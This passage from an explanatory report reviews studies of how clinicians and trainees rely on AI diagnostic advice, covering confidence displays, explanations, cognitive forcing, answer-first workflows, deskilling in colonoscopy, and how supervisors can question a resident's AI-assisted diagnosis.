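The experiments above provide little evidence about such conversations. Teng's and Kıyak's students read prepared text, and the physicians in Qazi's trial had prepared recommendations. Hayden's students did use a chatbot, but the published results compare only their rankings before and after using it. Conversation also makes RAIR and RSR harder to measure, because if a resident's questions lead the AI to change its answer, a researcher has to decide which answer counts as the advice.

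LLMs can express confidence in words or numbers, but it may not match their accuracy. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* describes research in which models' confidence scores somewhat indicated whether their answers were right, but tended to be too high. A trainee would need to know how often a model had been right at each level of stated confidence before she could use its scores to decide what to check.

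### What changes when models make fewer errors

Newer models have superseded the ones in these experiments. Qazi's and Khanna's groups used GPT-4o, and Chanda's physicians saw answers from Llama-4 Scout, an open model that a clinic could run on its own computers. In Chanda's tests on dermatology questions, GPT-5 answered 93% correctly and Llama-4 Scout about 87%, both using the same search system. OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.

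This matters less for the results on planted errors, because Qazi's and Teng's groups decided in advance which advice would be wrong. They measured how people respond to an error, not how often a model makes one. A newer model would make fewer errors, but its arguments for them might be more persuasive.

Fewer model errors should help patients unless doctors almost stop checking. Suppose a model advises on 1,000 cases and is wrong in 13% of them. If doctors follow half of its 130 wrong answers, they make 65 mistakes. With a model that is wrong in 7% of cases, they would have to follow 65 of its 70 wrong answers, or 93%, to make as many. The evidence that vigilance falls that far is weak, since the Berlin students did not become easier to mislead after a longer run of correct diagnoses, at least within a session of about two hours.

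Rarer errors make it harder to learn what an error looks like. A trainee who sees 20 cases has a 6% chance of meeting no errors with the first model and a 23% chance with the second. The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise, if better models fail mainly on unusual patients whom the trainee would misdiagnose too. A trainee could then have an excellent record with the AI without having practised disagreeing with it.

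How a model responds when it can't answer a question correctly also matters. Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly. On the other ten, the first gives wrong answers, while the second responds "I don't know" to eight and gives wrong answers to two. Although the models are equally accurate, a resident using the first has ten wrong answers to catch. With the second she has only two, and she knows to investigate the other eight questions herself or call a senior doctor.

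The second model is safer only if she keeps checking the answers it does give. After eight "I don't know" responses, she may assume that it would have flagged any other problem, just as an unmarked mammogram may reassure a reader. Her supervisor should tell her that a model that sometimes responds "I don't know" can still be wrong when it gives an answer, and should include a few of these wrong answers in her practice.

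## Asking for a first answer and showing how sure the AI is

An adviser can also report how sure it is of each answer, instead of only declining questions it can't handle. Aviation researchers tested this in the early 2000s with aids that helped pilots deal with ice.

### Pilots, ice and changing confidence values

Ice on the wings or tail can make an aircraft stall, but the two cases call for nearly opposite responses. In 2001, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reported an experiment in which 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing problem, and nine had a command display that showed what to do about it.

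Both displays helped when they were accurate, but pilots given wrong information did worse than pilots with no aid. Wrong information did the most harm when it came as a command and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. The paper therefore recommends status displays unless the aid is perfectly reliable. A status display leaves the pilot to work out the response, which gives her a chance to notice that something doesn't fit. For the resident with the chest pain patient, "start a blood thinner" is a command, while "severe chest pain, blood pressure entered for one arm only" describes the situation. Commands are probably riskier for a trainee than for a senior doctor, because much of what a trainee sees is unfamiliar.

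McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, added confidence values to a decision aid. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continually updated values for its confidence in its own performance. The second group had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work.

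A pilot who knows only an aid's overall accuracy can estimate how often it will be wrong, but not when. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time. If it is 95% sure in half of the cases and 65% sure in the other half, and both figures are accurate, seven of every eight errors fall in the second half, so she knows to spend more time checking those cases. The benefit disappears if the confidence values don't match the aid's real accuracy, and the values LLMs give for their own answers tend to be too high.

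### A traffic light for ChatGPT's answers

An earlier trial by Qazi's group found that wrong advice from ChatGPT lowered trained physicians' scores by 14 points. The group's June 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a confidence value taken from several models. In that trial, 72 physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into three of the recommendations.

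One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating and coloured light for each recommendation. Three models rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged their ratings to set the light. According to the trial's registration, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

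Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small or large. The score covers all six cases, including three in which the AI's advice contained errors. If the cues made no difference when the advice was sound, the gain on the three cases with errors was about 15 points.

The trial can't show which cue produced the effect, because no group saw only one of them. The benchmark figure was the same for every case, so it could make physicians more careful in general, but only the light could help them identify which three recommendations to doubt. McGuirl and Sarter's results also suggest that the light was responsible, since all their pilots knew the aid's overall reliability and differed only in whether they saw the changing values. Testing two more groups of physicians, each shown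 only one cue, would settle the question.

The light is less useful when the checking models share the adviser's mistake. One of the three checkers was GPT-5.1, so ChatGPT was partly checking its own answers. This mattered less in the trial than it would on a ward, because the researchers had written the errors and the models were not judging their own mistakes. Suppose ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy is 90% and it rates its own wrong answer 100. If a second model agrees, the third has to rate the answer below 70 to turn the light red. If both other models make the same mistake, the light will be orange or green.

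How often that happens depends on how similar the models' weaknesses are. If each of the two outside models misses 30 of every 100 wrong answers, both will miss about 9 when their failures are unrelated and 30 when they fail on the same patients.

Models can also agree because they all lack the same fact. The resident never typed in her patient's blood pressures, so three models given her description could all diagnose a heart attack with high confidence. The physicians in the trial had complete written cases, so the trial did not test this. A supervisor should tell residents that the light is based only on the information they entered.

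### Surgeons who trusted the AI less but performed about the same

In May 2026, surgeons in London removed a tumour from a patient's pituitary gland, at the base of the brain, while an AI identified nearby nerves and blood vessels on live video, according to The Next Web's *London surgeons remove brain tumour in first AI-assisted operation of its kind*. The Pituitary Foundation reports that the AI's developers at University College London had studied how best to communicate the model's confidence to the surgeon.

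*Calibrating trust in AI-assisted pituitary surgery* (2026) describes a randomised online trial. Seventy clinicians with experience of pituitary surgery took part, and 64 finished. They watched six video clips of operations and outlined the sella, the bony hollow that holds the gland, first alone and then with an AI's outline available. One group saw only the AI's outline. The other also received background on the model, including earlier publications about it, and a label showing how reliable each outline was.

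When the AI performed best, median trust was 5.00 out of 7 in both groups. When it performed worst, trust was 3.00 with the labels and background and 3.67 without them, a significant difference. The researchers scored each drawing by its overlap with the correct outline:

overlap score = 2 × shared area ÷ (area of the drawing + area of the correct outline)

A perfect drawing scores 1. Both groups drew better with the AI than alone, but their scores did not differ significantly on the clips where the AI performed best or worst.

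Better-calibrated trust didn't improve the drawings, perhaps because a surgeon can learn from a label that an outline is poor but not where the sella is. A surgeon who doesn't know where it is can't draw a better outline, and one who does can probably see the error without a label. Trust fell from 5.00 to 3.67 even in the group without labels, so these clinicians had noticed much of the decline themselves. Similarly, a resident who correctly doubts an LLM's diagnosis still has to find the right one.

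The labels may have made clinicians' scores more consistent when the AI was inaccurate. The middle half of scores spanned 0.07 with the labels and background, compared with 0.21 without them. If the labels prevented the worst drawings, that could matter more to patients than a change in the average. But the narrower range could also mean fewer excellent drawings. With about 30 people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest difference in performance.

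### Explanations as a safeguard

A confidence label shows the user whether to doubt an answer, and an explanation is supposed to show why. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a biased model. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read cases of sudden breathing failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to *The Hospitalist*, 226 of them saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone.

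AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. A standard model raised this to 75.9%, or 77.4% with explanations. A systematically biased model lowered it to 61.7%, or 63.9% with explanations. The explanations therefore recovered about a fifth of the accuracy lost with the biased model, and this improvement was not statistically significant. They helped almost as much with the standard model, which suggests they did little to reveal the bias. Two-thirds of the clinicians did not know that an AI could be biased by patients' demographics, so many may not have known what to look for.

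These explanations were image-based. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which similar explanations added little for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. An AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding an explanation raised it only to 88.5%, and that further gain could be due to chance.

Written explanations did better in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans, to diagnose either alone or with advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points over working alone and by 7.2 points over a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A list of five possible diagnoses, each briefly justified, gave no significant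 benefit, and *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that it made radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice.

Part of the difference may come from the accuracy of the advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a plain answer, while the first diagnosis on its lists was right in 65%. Radiologists who copied the AI would therefore have scored 5 percentage points higher with the step-by-step format than with plain answers, even without using the explanations to catch errors.

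Experience probably matters too. The radiologists had worked in medicine for an average of 13.6 years, while Khanna's participants were medical students, for whom wrong advice was more damaging when it came with reasons.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five experiments with 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem alone. A coloured area on an X-ray shows where the model found something important, but the resident still has to interpret it herself. If an LLM told her that it had ruled out a torn aorta because the blood pressure was equal in both arms, she could check that in a minute.

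### Making people think before they accept

If people skip explanations because checking them takes effort, a designer can require some of that effort. Cognitive forcing does this by interrupting a decision so that the person has to think it through. Doctors and pilots already used versions of it, such as checklists and a pause to rule out another diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice.

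Their 199 participants were members of the public. Each question showed a photograph of a meal, and the participant had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI suggested a swap and was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others used one of three forcing designs:

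- they answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer
- they waited 30 seconds for the advice
- they saw the advice only if they clicked a button

| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

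Forcing reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, participants still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. Judging from the averages, forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain from reducing over-reliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* also notes that forcing reduced reliance on correct advice.

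At those rates, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the errors that forcing prevents would have to be about five times as serious as the ones it causes for forcing to be worthwhile. That could easily be true of giving a blood thinner to a patient with a torn aorta, but not of most decisions a resident makes in a shift, so a hospital might reserve forcing for a short list of dangerous decisions.

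The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment is not evidence that answering first works better than waiting. People over-relied less with designs they found harder and liked less. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can add to mental load and lower performance.

Forcing also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. When the AI was wrong, both groups became better at spotting the right ingredient to remove, but only the first group became significantly better at finding the best replacement (from 2% to 11%). A pause may prompt a trainee to doubt the AI, but she still has to work out the right answer.

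Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The designs may have failed because nothing in a patient's file settles whether he will be violent, whereas a person who pauses over a photograph of a meal can see the bread on the plate. Across the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, changes to the advice or its presentation improved appropriate reliance in seven, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six.

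### Who gives an opinion first

Most people in forcing experiments are not experts at the task, but Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists. The radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray, and eight recorded their own findings first. An earlier experiment by Fogliato's group on predicting re-arrests had found no clear effect of order.

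This time, the order had a modest effect. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag before answering reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. The difference came mainly from non-urgent findings. On findings where experts usually agree, seeing the AI first raised accuracy from 94% to 96% when the AI was right and lowered it from 66% to 62% when the AI was wrong.

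Radiologists who had answered first changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, about 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with the AI. They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. That is a drawback for a trainee, since disagreeing with a good AI is one of the best reasons to call a senior doctor. Answering first did not lengthen the task.

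In 2026, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders with an LLM in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Seventy US physicians, 39 of them residents, diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to work as a colleague. It gave its analysis, then set its diagnoses beside the physician's, pointed out disagreements and criticised each diagnosis. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first using conventional resources, then pasted their answers into the system and revised them.

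Physicians who consulted the AI first scored 85%. Those who answered on their own first scored 75%, then 82% after consulting the AI, though some of that gain may have come from taking a second look. The difference between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance. The AI alone averaged 87%, higher than either group.

On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most affect a patient's care, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first. But the AI was better than the physicians at these cases, so anything that moved them closer to its answers would tend to raise their scores. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show which order protects better against a wrong answer. Some of the AI's advice did do harm. Among physicians who answered first, scores on these decisions fell in 12 cases after they consulted the AI and rose in 52.

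These physicians were much more willing to change their minds than the veterinary radiologists. All 14 who never asked the AI a follow-up question still changed something. The physicians had to decide explicitly whether to revise or keep each answer and had a written critique to respond to, whereas the radiologists saw only flags and percentages. The physicians had also volunteered for a study of AI, and most already used it.

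Going second also affected the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in its supposedly independent analysis 48% of the time when it had already seen them, compared with 3% when it went first. The researchers had told the model to disregard the physician's answer, but it did not reliably do so.

A hospital can avoid this and still ask the resident to answer first. The software can send the AI the patient's details without the resident's diagnosis, and hide the AI's analysis until she has written her own, so that they form their first answers independently. In Everett's trial, answering first took about a minute longer per case, a difference that was not statistically significant. That time also gives a trainee practice at making a diagnosis. The hospital should also require her to call a senior doctor about any serious disagreement, because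 the veterinary radiologists who answered first were less inclined to ask.

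## What happens to skill when the AI is removed

Asking a resident to answer first helps only if she can reach a sensible diagnosis by herself. Suppose an AI gets 20 cases wrong, and she would get 10 of them right unaided. If she keeps her right answers but can't fix the rest, she makes 10 errors. If her skill fades until she would get only 5 right, she makes 15. Her relative self-reliance (RSR) is 100% both times, because it counts only cases where she starts with the right answer. A hospital that tracked RSR alone would miss the decline.

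Someone who loses track of a task while automation runs it can recover when they take over again, but someone who lacks the skill cannot do the task well even with full attention. Researchers call this deskilling if the person once had the skill, and never-skilling if reliance on AI kept them from acquiring it. Showing deskilling requires comparing the same people's unaided work before and after they used AI, while showing never-skilling requires comparing people who learned with AI to people who learned without it.

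### Colonoscopies without AI, before and after its introduction

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. The AI marked possible growths on the live video. Because the centres were in a trial, the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with unassisted ones from the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the change, when doctors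 were still getting used to the system.

| Colonoscopies | Number | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unassisted rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the difference remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. Sánchez searched the medical literature for direct evidence of deskilling from AI and found only this study.

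The AI-assisted rate is a reason to doubt that deskilling explains the whole fall. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised detection by 8.1 points on average. If the patients had been the same and the doctors equally careful, the rate with AI should have been well above 28.4%. It was 3 points lower, though that difference could be due to chance. Either the doctors had become less careful even when using AI, or something else lowered detection both with and without it.

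A change in patients could have lowered the adenoma detection rate. The centres performed 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the later period, nearly twice as many as before, mainly because Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed them to take more people from their waiting lists. The doctors may therefore have seen patients with fewer adenomas. The researchers could adjust only roughly for this, because more than a third of the records lacked a reason for the colonoscopy. Hurried doctors also find fewer adenomas. The doctors may have been no busier overall, since the screening work had stopped, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were rushing.

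The fall also varied between centres. The centre with the highest starting rate dropped from 39.7% to 27.6%, while the two with the lowest starting rates dropped by only about 1 and 4 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regression to the mean may have contributed, since an unusually high rate in one period tends to be followed by one closer to average. That could explain why the highest rate fell furthest, but it does not easily explain why the lowest rates also fell, since regression to the mean would tend to raise them.

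The study found no sign that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths. They found about the same number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods, and they found cancer in 6 patients before and 8 after. Such findings are rare, though, so the study could not have detected a small change.

If the AI did cause the fall, the most likely explanation is a change in attention. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience, so they are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused when it is off. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the journal *Endoscopy*, describes the fall as greatest among less experienced doctors, but the study included no such doctors. The study's results are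 about deskilling and can't show what happens to someone who learns colonoscopy with AI from the start.

### Does the effect last?

A loss of attention might reverse once the AI is permanently removed. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian study in which 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before using AI, while using it, and after its removal. The researchers measured how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

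| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors didn't benefit from the AI or get worse once it was removed. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the doctors in their own study had stopped, so any deskilling may be temporary. If that is right, the risk is greatest where AI is available most of the time but not always, as in a hospital whose software sometimes goes down.

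Most of the improvement that the inexperienced doctors seem to have kept comes from a change in who did the colonoscopies. Three of the seven, who had lower rates to begin with, did very few in the last phase. The other four, who did 420 of the 476, went from 37.5% before AI to 38.8% after it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors and patients, almost no gain remained.

This result is less reassuring for trainees than it looks. By the last phase, the inexperienced doctors were on average 17 months further into the study and might have been expected to improve with practice, but they didn't clearly do so. The AI may have held them back, or their detection rates may already have plateaued, as trainees' rates did after their first 300 colonoscopies in a study that Pedersen and colleagues cite. The trial can't show which, because it had no group that trained over the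 same months without AI.

A Japanese hospital put AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms and followed the results for three years. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports that adenoma detection did not decline in the rooms without AI. In those rooms, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving, while those who had started with low rates showed no clear change. The study excluded novices, and the editorial in *Endoscopy* notes that the study team included developers of the AI.

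A steady detection rate can also hide changes in what doctors find. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it, and suggests that the AI may distract them with tiny growths. This finding concerns work with the AI on, but it is a reason to test how well doctors find dangerous growths without AI, as well as their overall detection rate.

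### Learning a task with AI from the start

In the 2025 pilot study *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistants*, Nelson, Kas and colleagues looked for never-skilling in a simplified version of keyhole surgery. Keyhole surgeons work from the picture from a camera on a thin tube, and the camera often points in a different direction from the way the tube moves. The 24 participants, aged 18 to 25, used a mouse and keyboard to steer a virtual camera until they could see all of a circle inside a box.

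Eight participants trained without help, eight with a passive assistant that showed the camera and its surroundings from outside, and eight with an active assistant that displayed where to move the mouse and which keys to press. Both assistants were simulated and sometimes slightly wrong about which way the box was facing. After four weekly training sessions, everyone took a test without help.

In the test, people trained with the passive assistant moved the camera along a path 1.57 times as long as the ideal one, compared with 2.75 times for those trained with the active assistant. On a second measure of path length, the passive group scored 1.78, the unassisted group 1.95 and the active group 2.59, but these differences could be due to chance.

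Nelson and colleagues conclude that participants did not come to rely significantly on the assistants, but with eight people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Its results fit the possibility that learners benefit from being shown the situation but not from being told each move. The pilots who flew in icing conditions also coped better with wrong information when a display described the problem than when it told them what to do. A surgical trainee would probably learn more from an AI that labels a blood vessel than from one that tells her where to cut, though Nelson and colleagues did not test this, and their task was far simpler than an operation.

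Larger studies have found the same risk in other subjects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a randomized trial with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores on practice problems by 48%, but on a later exam that everyone took unaided, they scored 17% lower than students who had practised without it. The paper also describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic conversation while an AI assessed and guided them, and their skills improved markedly. The results may differ because the mathematics students could let the AI do the work, while the people practising conversation had to do it themselves.

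### Medical students who rated their own thinking

The most hopeful evidence from medicine comes from a survey of 372 senior medical students in China, *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026). The students spent 12 months on the wards, where they used AI to help with diagnosis, supervised by senior doctors. At the start, after six months and at the end, they answered questions about how much they used the AI, how well they understood it and how critically they thought about medical problems.

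Students who used the AI more at the start tended to report better critical thinking a year later, even after the researchers allowed for their earlier scores. The link was stronger among students who wanted to master the subject and had more experience with technology. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the link to AI literacy, the ability to understand and evaluate an AI's output. They put this part at 38%, but dividing their figure for the indirect link (0.142) by the total (0.237) gives 60%.

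These results don't show that the students could reason well without AI, because nobody tested them without it. The students rated themselves, and those who think highly of their abilities may score themselves highly on all three sets of questions. People can also misjudge how much they depend on an AI, as Ren found. The average critical thinking score rose from 4.23 to 4.78 over the year, but a year on the wards should improve students' thinking anyway, and the study had no comparison group without AI.

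Yang and colleagues warn against assuming the same benefits without supervision. That seems right, since a senior doctor who asks a student to defend the AI's diagnosis makes her do some of the reasoning. But every student in the study was supervised, so the study can't show how much of the benefit, if there was any, came from supervision.

### How programmers used AI, and what they learned

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 programmers had to learn Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them knew. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it, and the researchers told them to work as fast as they could. Half had an AI assistant that could write both programs for them. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which tested whether they understood Trio's main ideas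 and could read and find errors in code that used it.

According to Anthropic, programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a person most needs to check an AI's work. Programmers without AI had made more mistakes with Trio while working, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned by fixing those mistakes.

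The researchers also watched recordings of the participants' screens and grouped most of the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
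| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The programmers who asked about concepts or requested explanations scored about as well as those who had no AI. Those who had the AI find their errors did worst and took longest, even though they worked hard and asked many questions. A supervisor therefore can't judge how much a trainee is learning by how busy she is with the AI. Her learning seems to depend on whether she asks questions to understand the problem or to have the AI solve it. For example, a resident could ask an LLM why unequal blood pressures suggest a torn aorta, or she could paste in the whole case and ask what to prescribe.

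These groups are very small, and the participants chose how to use the AI. Those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio, so telling others to do the same might not raise scores as much. The same caution applies to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026). People who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once the AI was removed, but people who struggle with puzzles are also more likely to ask for help.

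The comparison between programmers with and without AI is stronger because the researchers assigned people at random. But the quiz came minutes after the task, so it can't show whether the gap would last. More than half of the participants had also been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic calls them "mostly junior". They had a lot of knowledge to check the AI's code against. A first-year resident would know much less about her field, so never-skilling could be a bigger problem for her.

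Weak unaided skill would also be hard to spot. Yao (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers in *When the Scaffold Stays On* and argues that two people can produce the same AI-assisted work even if one used AI alongside practice and the other used it instead of practicing. The difference may appear only when they have to work without AI.

### When a skill can safely lapse

Some skills do become unnecessary. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they no longer need to, because better technology lets them deal with many of those complications without open surgery. Ong and colleagues recall similar unfounded fears about calculators in schools. They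 doubt that the comparison fully applies to AI, because AI is taking over judgement and interpretation as well as routine steps.

Chehade's argument depends on what happens when the tool fails. Keyhole surgeons could let their open-surgery skills lapse to the extent that they had another way to handle complications. When they still have to open the abdomen, someone present must know how. Chehade gives no figures on how often that happens or how those patients fare. His account therefore gives reason to expect some skills to become obsolete, but it doesn't show that losing them has been safe.

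It also matters whether anyone notices the failure. If a hospital's AI goes offline, everyone knows, and the staff can postpone a routine colonoscopy or send scans elsewhere. If an LLM wrongly diagnoses a heart attack while otherwise working normally, the resident needs her own diagnostic skill to notice the error. So clinicians can safely lose a skill that serves only as a backup for outages once there is another backup, but they still need the skill of checking the AI's answers unless something else checks them as well as they would.

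*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When their firm took it away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. A doctor treating a torn aorta would not have the day that an accountant can usually spend relearning a task.

A hospital could apply these conditions to one skill at a time. Doctors might safely forget a dosing formula if the pharmacy independently recalculates every dose. They should still be able to recognise a torn aorta, because missing one can kill the patient within hours and the only other check may be a senior doctor who has read the same AI output.

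### Practising without the automation

Airlines faced this problem before hospitals did. In a 2013 safety alert, the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that continuous use of automatic flight systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly when something goes wrong. It encouraged airlines to promote flying by hand during periods of low workload, both in training and on ordinary flights. It also asked them to make sure pilots know when to use the automation, such as when workload is high.

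There is some evidence that recent practice matters. In 2010 Ebbatson and colleagues found that the way airline pilots handled the controls in a manual test was related to how much they had flown very recently. But pilots who fly more may differ in other ways, and the study did not test whether scheduled practice prevents a decline in skill.

A 2014 experiment by Casner and colleagues suggests that pilots should practise the thinking that manual flight requires, not only controlling the aircraft by hand. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. For doctors, the equivalent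 would be to practise diagnosis without AI, not only the physical steps of a procedure.

Working without AI some of the time may not be enough to prevent deskilling. After AI arrived, the Polish doctors still did 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies without it, far more unaided practice than most hospitals would schedule, and their detection rate still fell. If deskilling caused the drop, that practice did not prevent it. One reason may be that a doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually never finds out, whereas a pilot flying by hand can see on the instruments that the plane has drifted off course. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

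Unaided practice should therefore come with feedback. Doctors could review recorded colonoscopies in which experts have already located every growth, then see what they missed. Practicing on recordings also avoids putting patients at risk. If AI raises detection by the 8 percentage points found in trials, then in every 100 colonoscopies performed without it for practice, doctors would find no adenoma in about 8 patients in whom AI would have helped them find one.

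For scans and written cases, a resident who answers before seeing the AI's advice gets practice similar to working without the AI, and patients still get its help. She should also work through some cases with a known outcome and no AI, because she may not try as hard if she expects to see the AI's answer in a minute.

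## How supervisors and institutions check a trainee's reliance

Telling residents to answer before they see the AI's advice does little unless someone reviews their first answer and what they did after seeing the advice. The senior doctor who signs off on the case is usually responsible for this review, but may have only a few minutes per patient, and the finished note doesn't show whether the diagnosis came from the resident or the AI.

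### Questioning one AI-assisted diagnosis

Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, give supervisors a set of questions called DEFT-AI, which stands for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and a recommendation about AI use. They want to prevent deskilling, never-skilling and "mis-skilling", in which a learner learns the AI's mistakes as good practice.

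The conversation starts whenever a learner has used an AI's judgement but cannot trace how the AI reached it. Suppose that, before giving the blood thinner, the resident with the chest pain patient tells her supervisor that the LLM diagnosed a heart attack.

In the diagnosis step, he asks her to reason aloud and then to describe how she used the AI. According to *Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use*, a summary of the article, he should ask which tool she used, what she typed, whether she tested the answer with follow-up prompts, and whether the AI supplemented her own thinking or replaced it. Her prompt describes the pain but leaves out the blood pressures, so he can find the gap without knowing how an LLM works.

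Next the supervisor asks what evidence supports a heart attack, what counts against it and how the trainee checked the AI's answer. In *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, Hill suggests asking whether she read the sources the AI cited. The supervisor can also have her present the case again without the AI. If she mentions the unequal pressures but can't say what they suggest, she needs to learn about the aorta. If she can explain them at once, she probably stopped thinking about the case when the AI answered.

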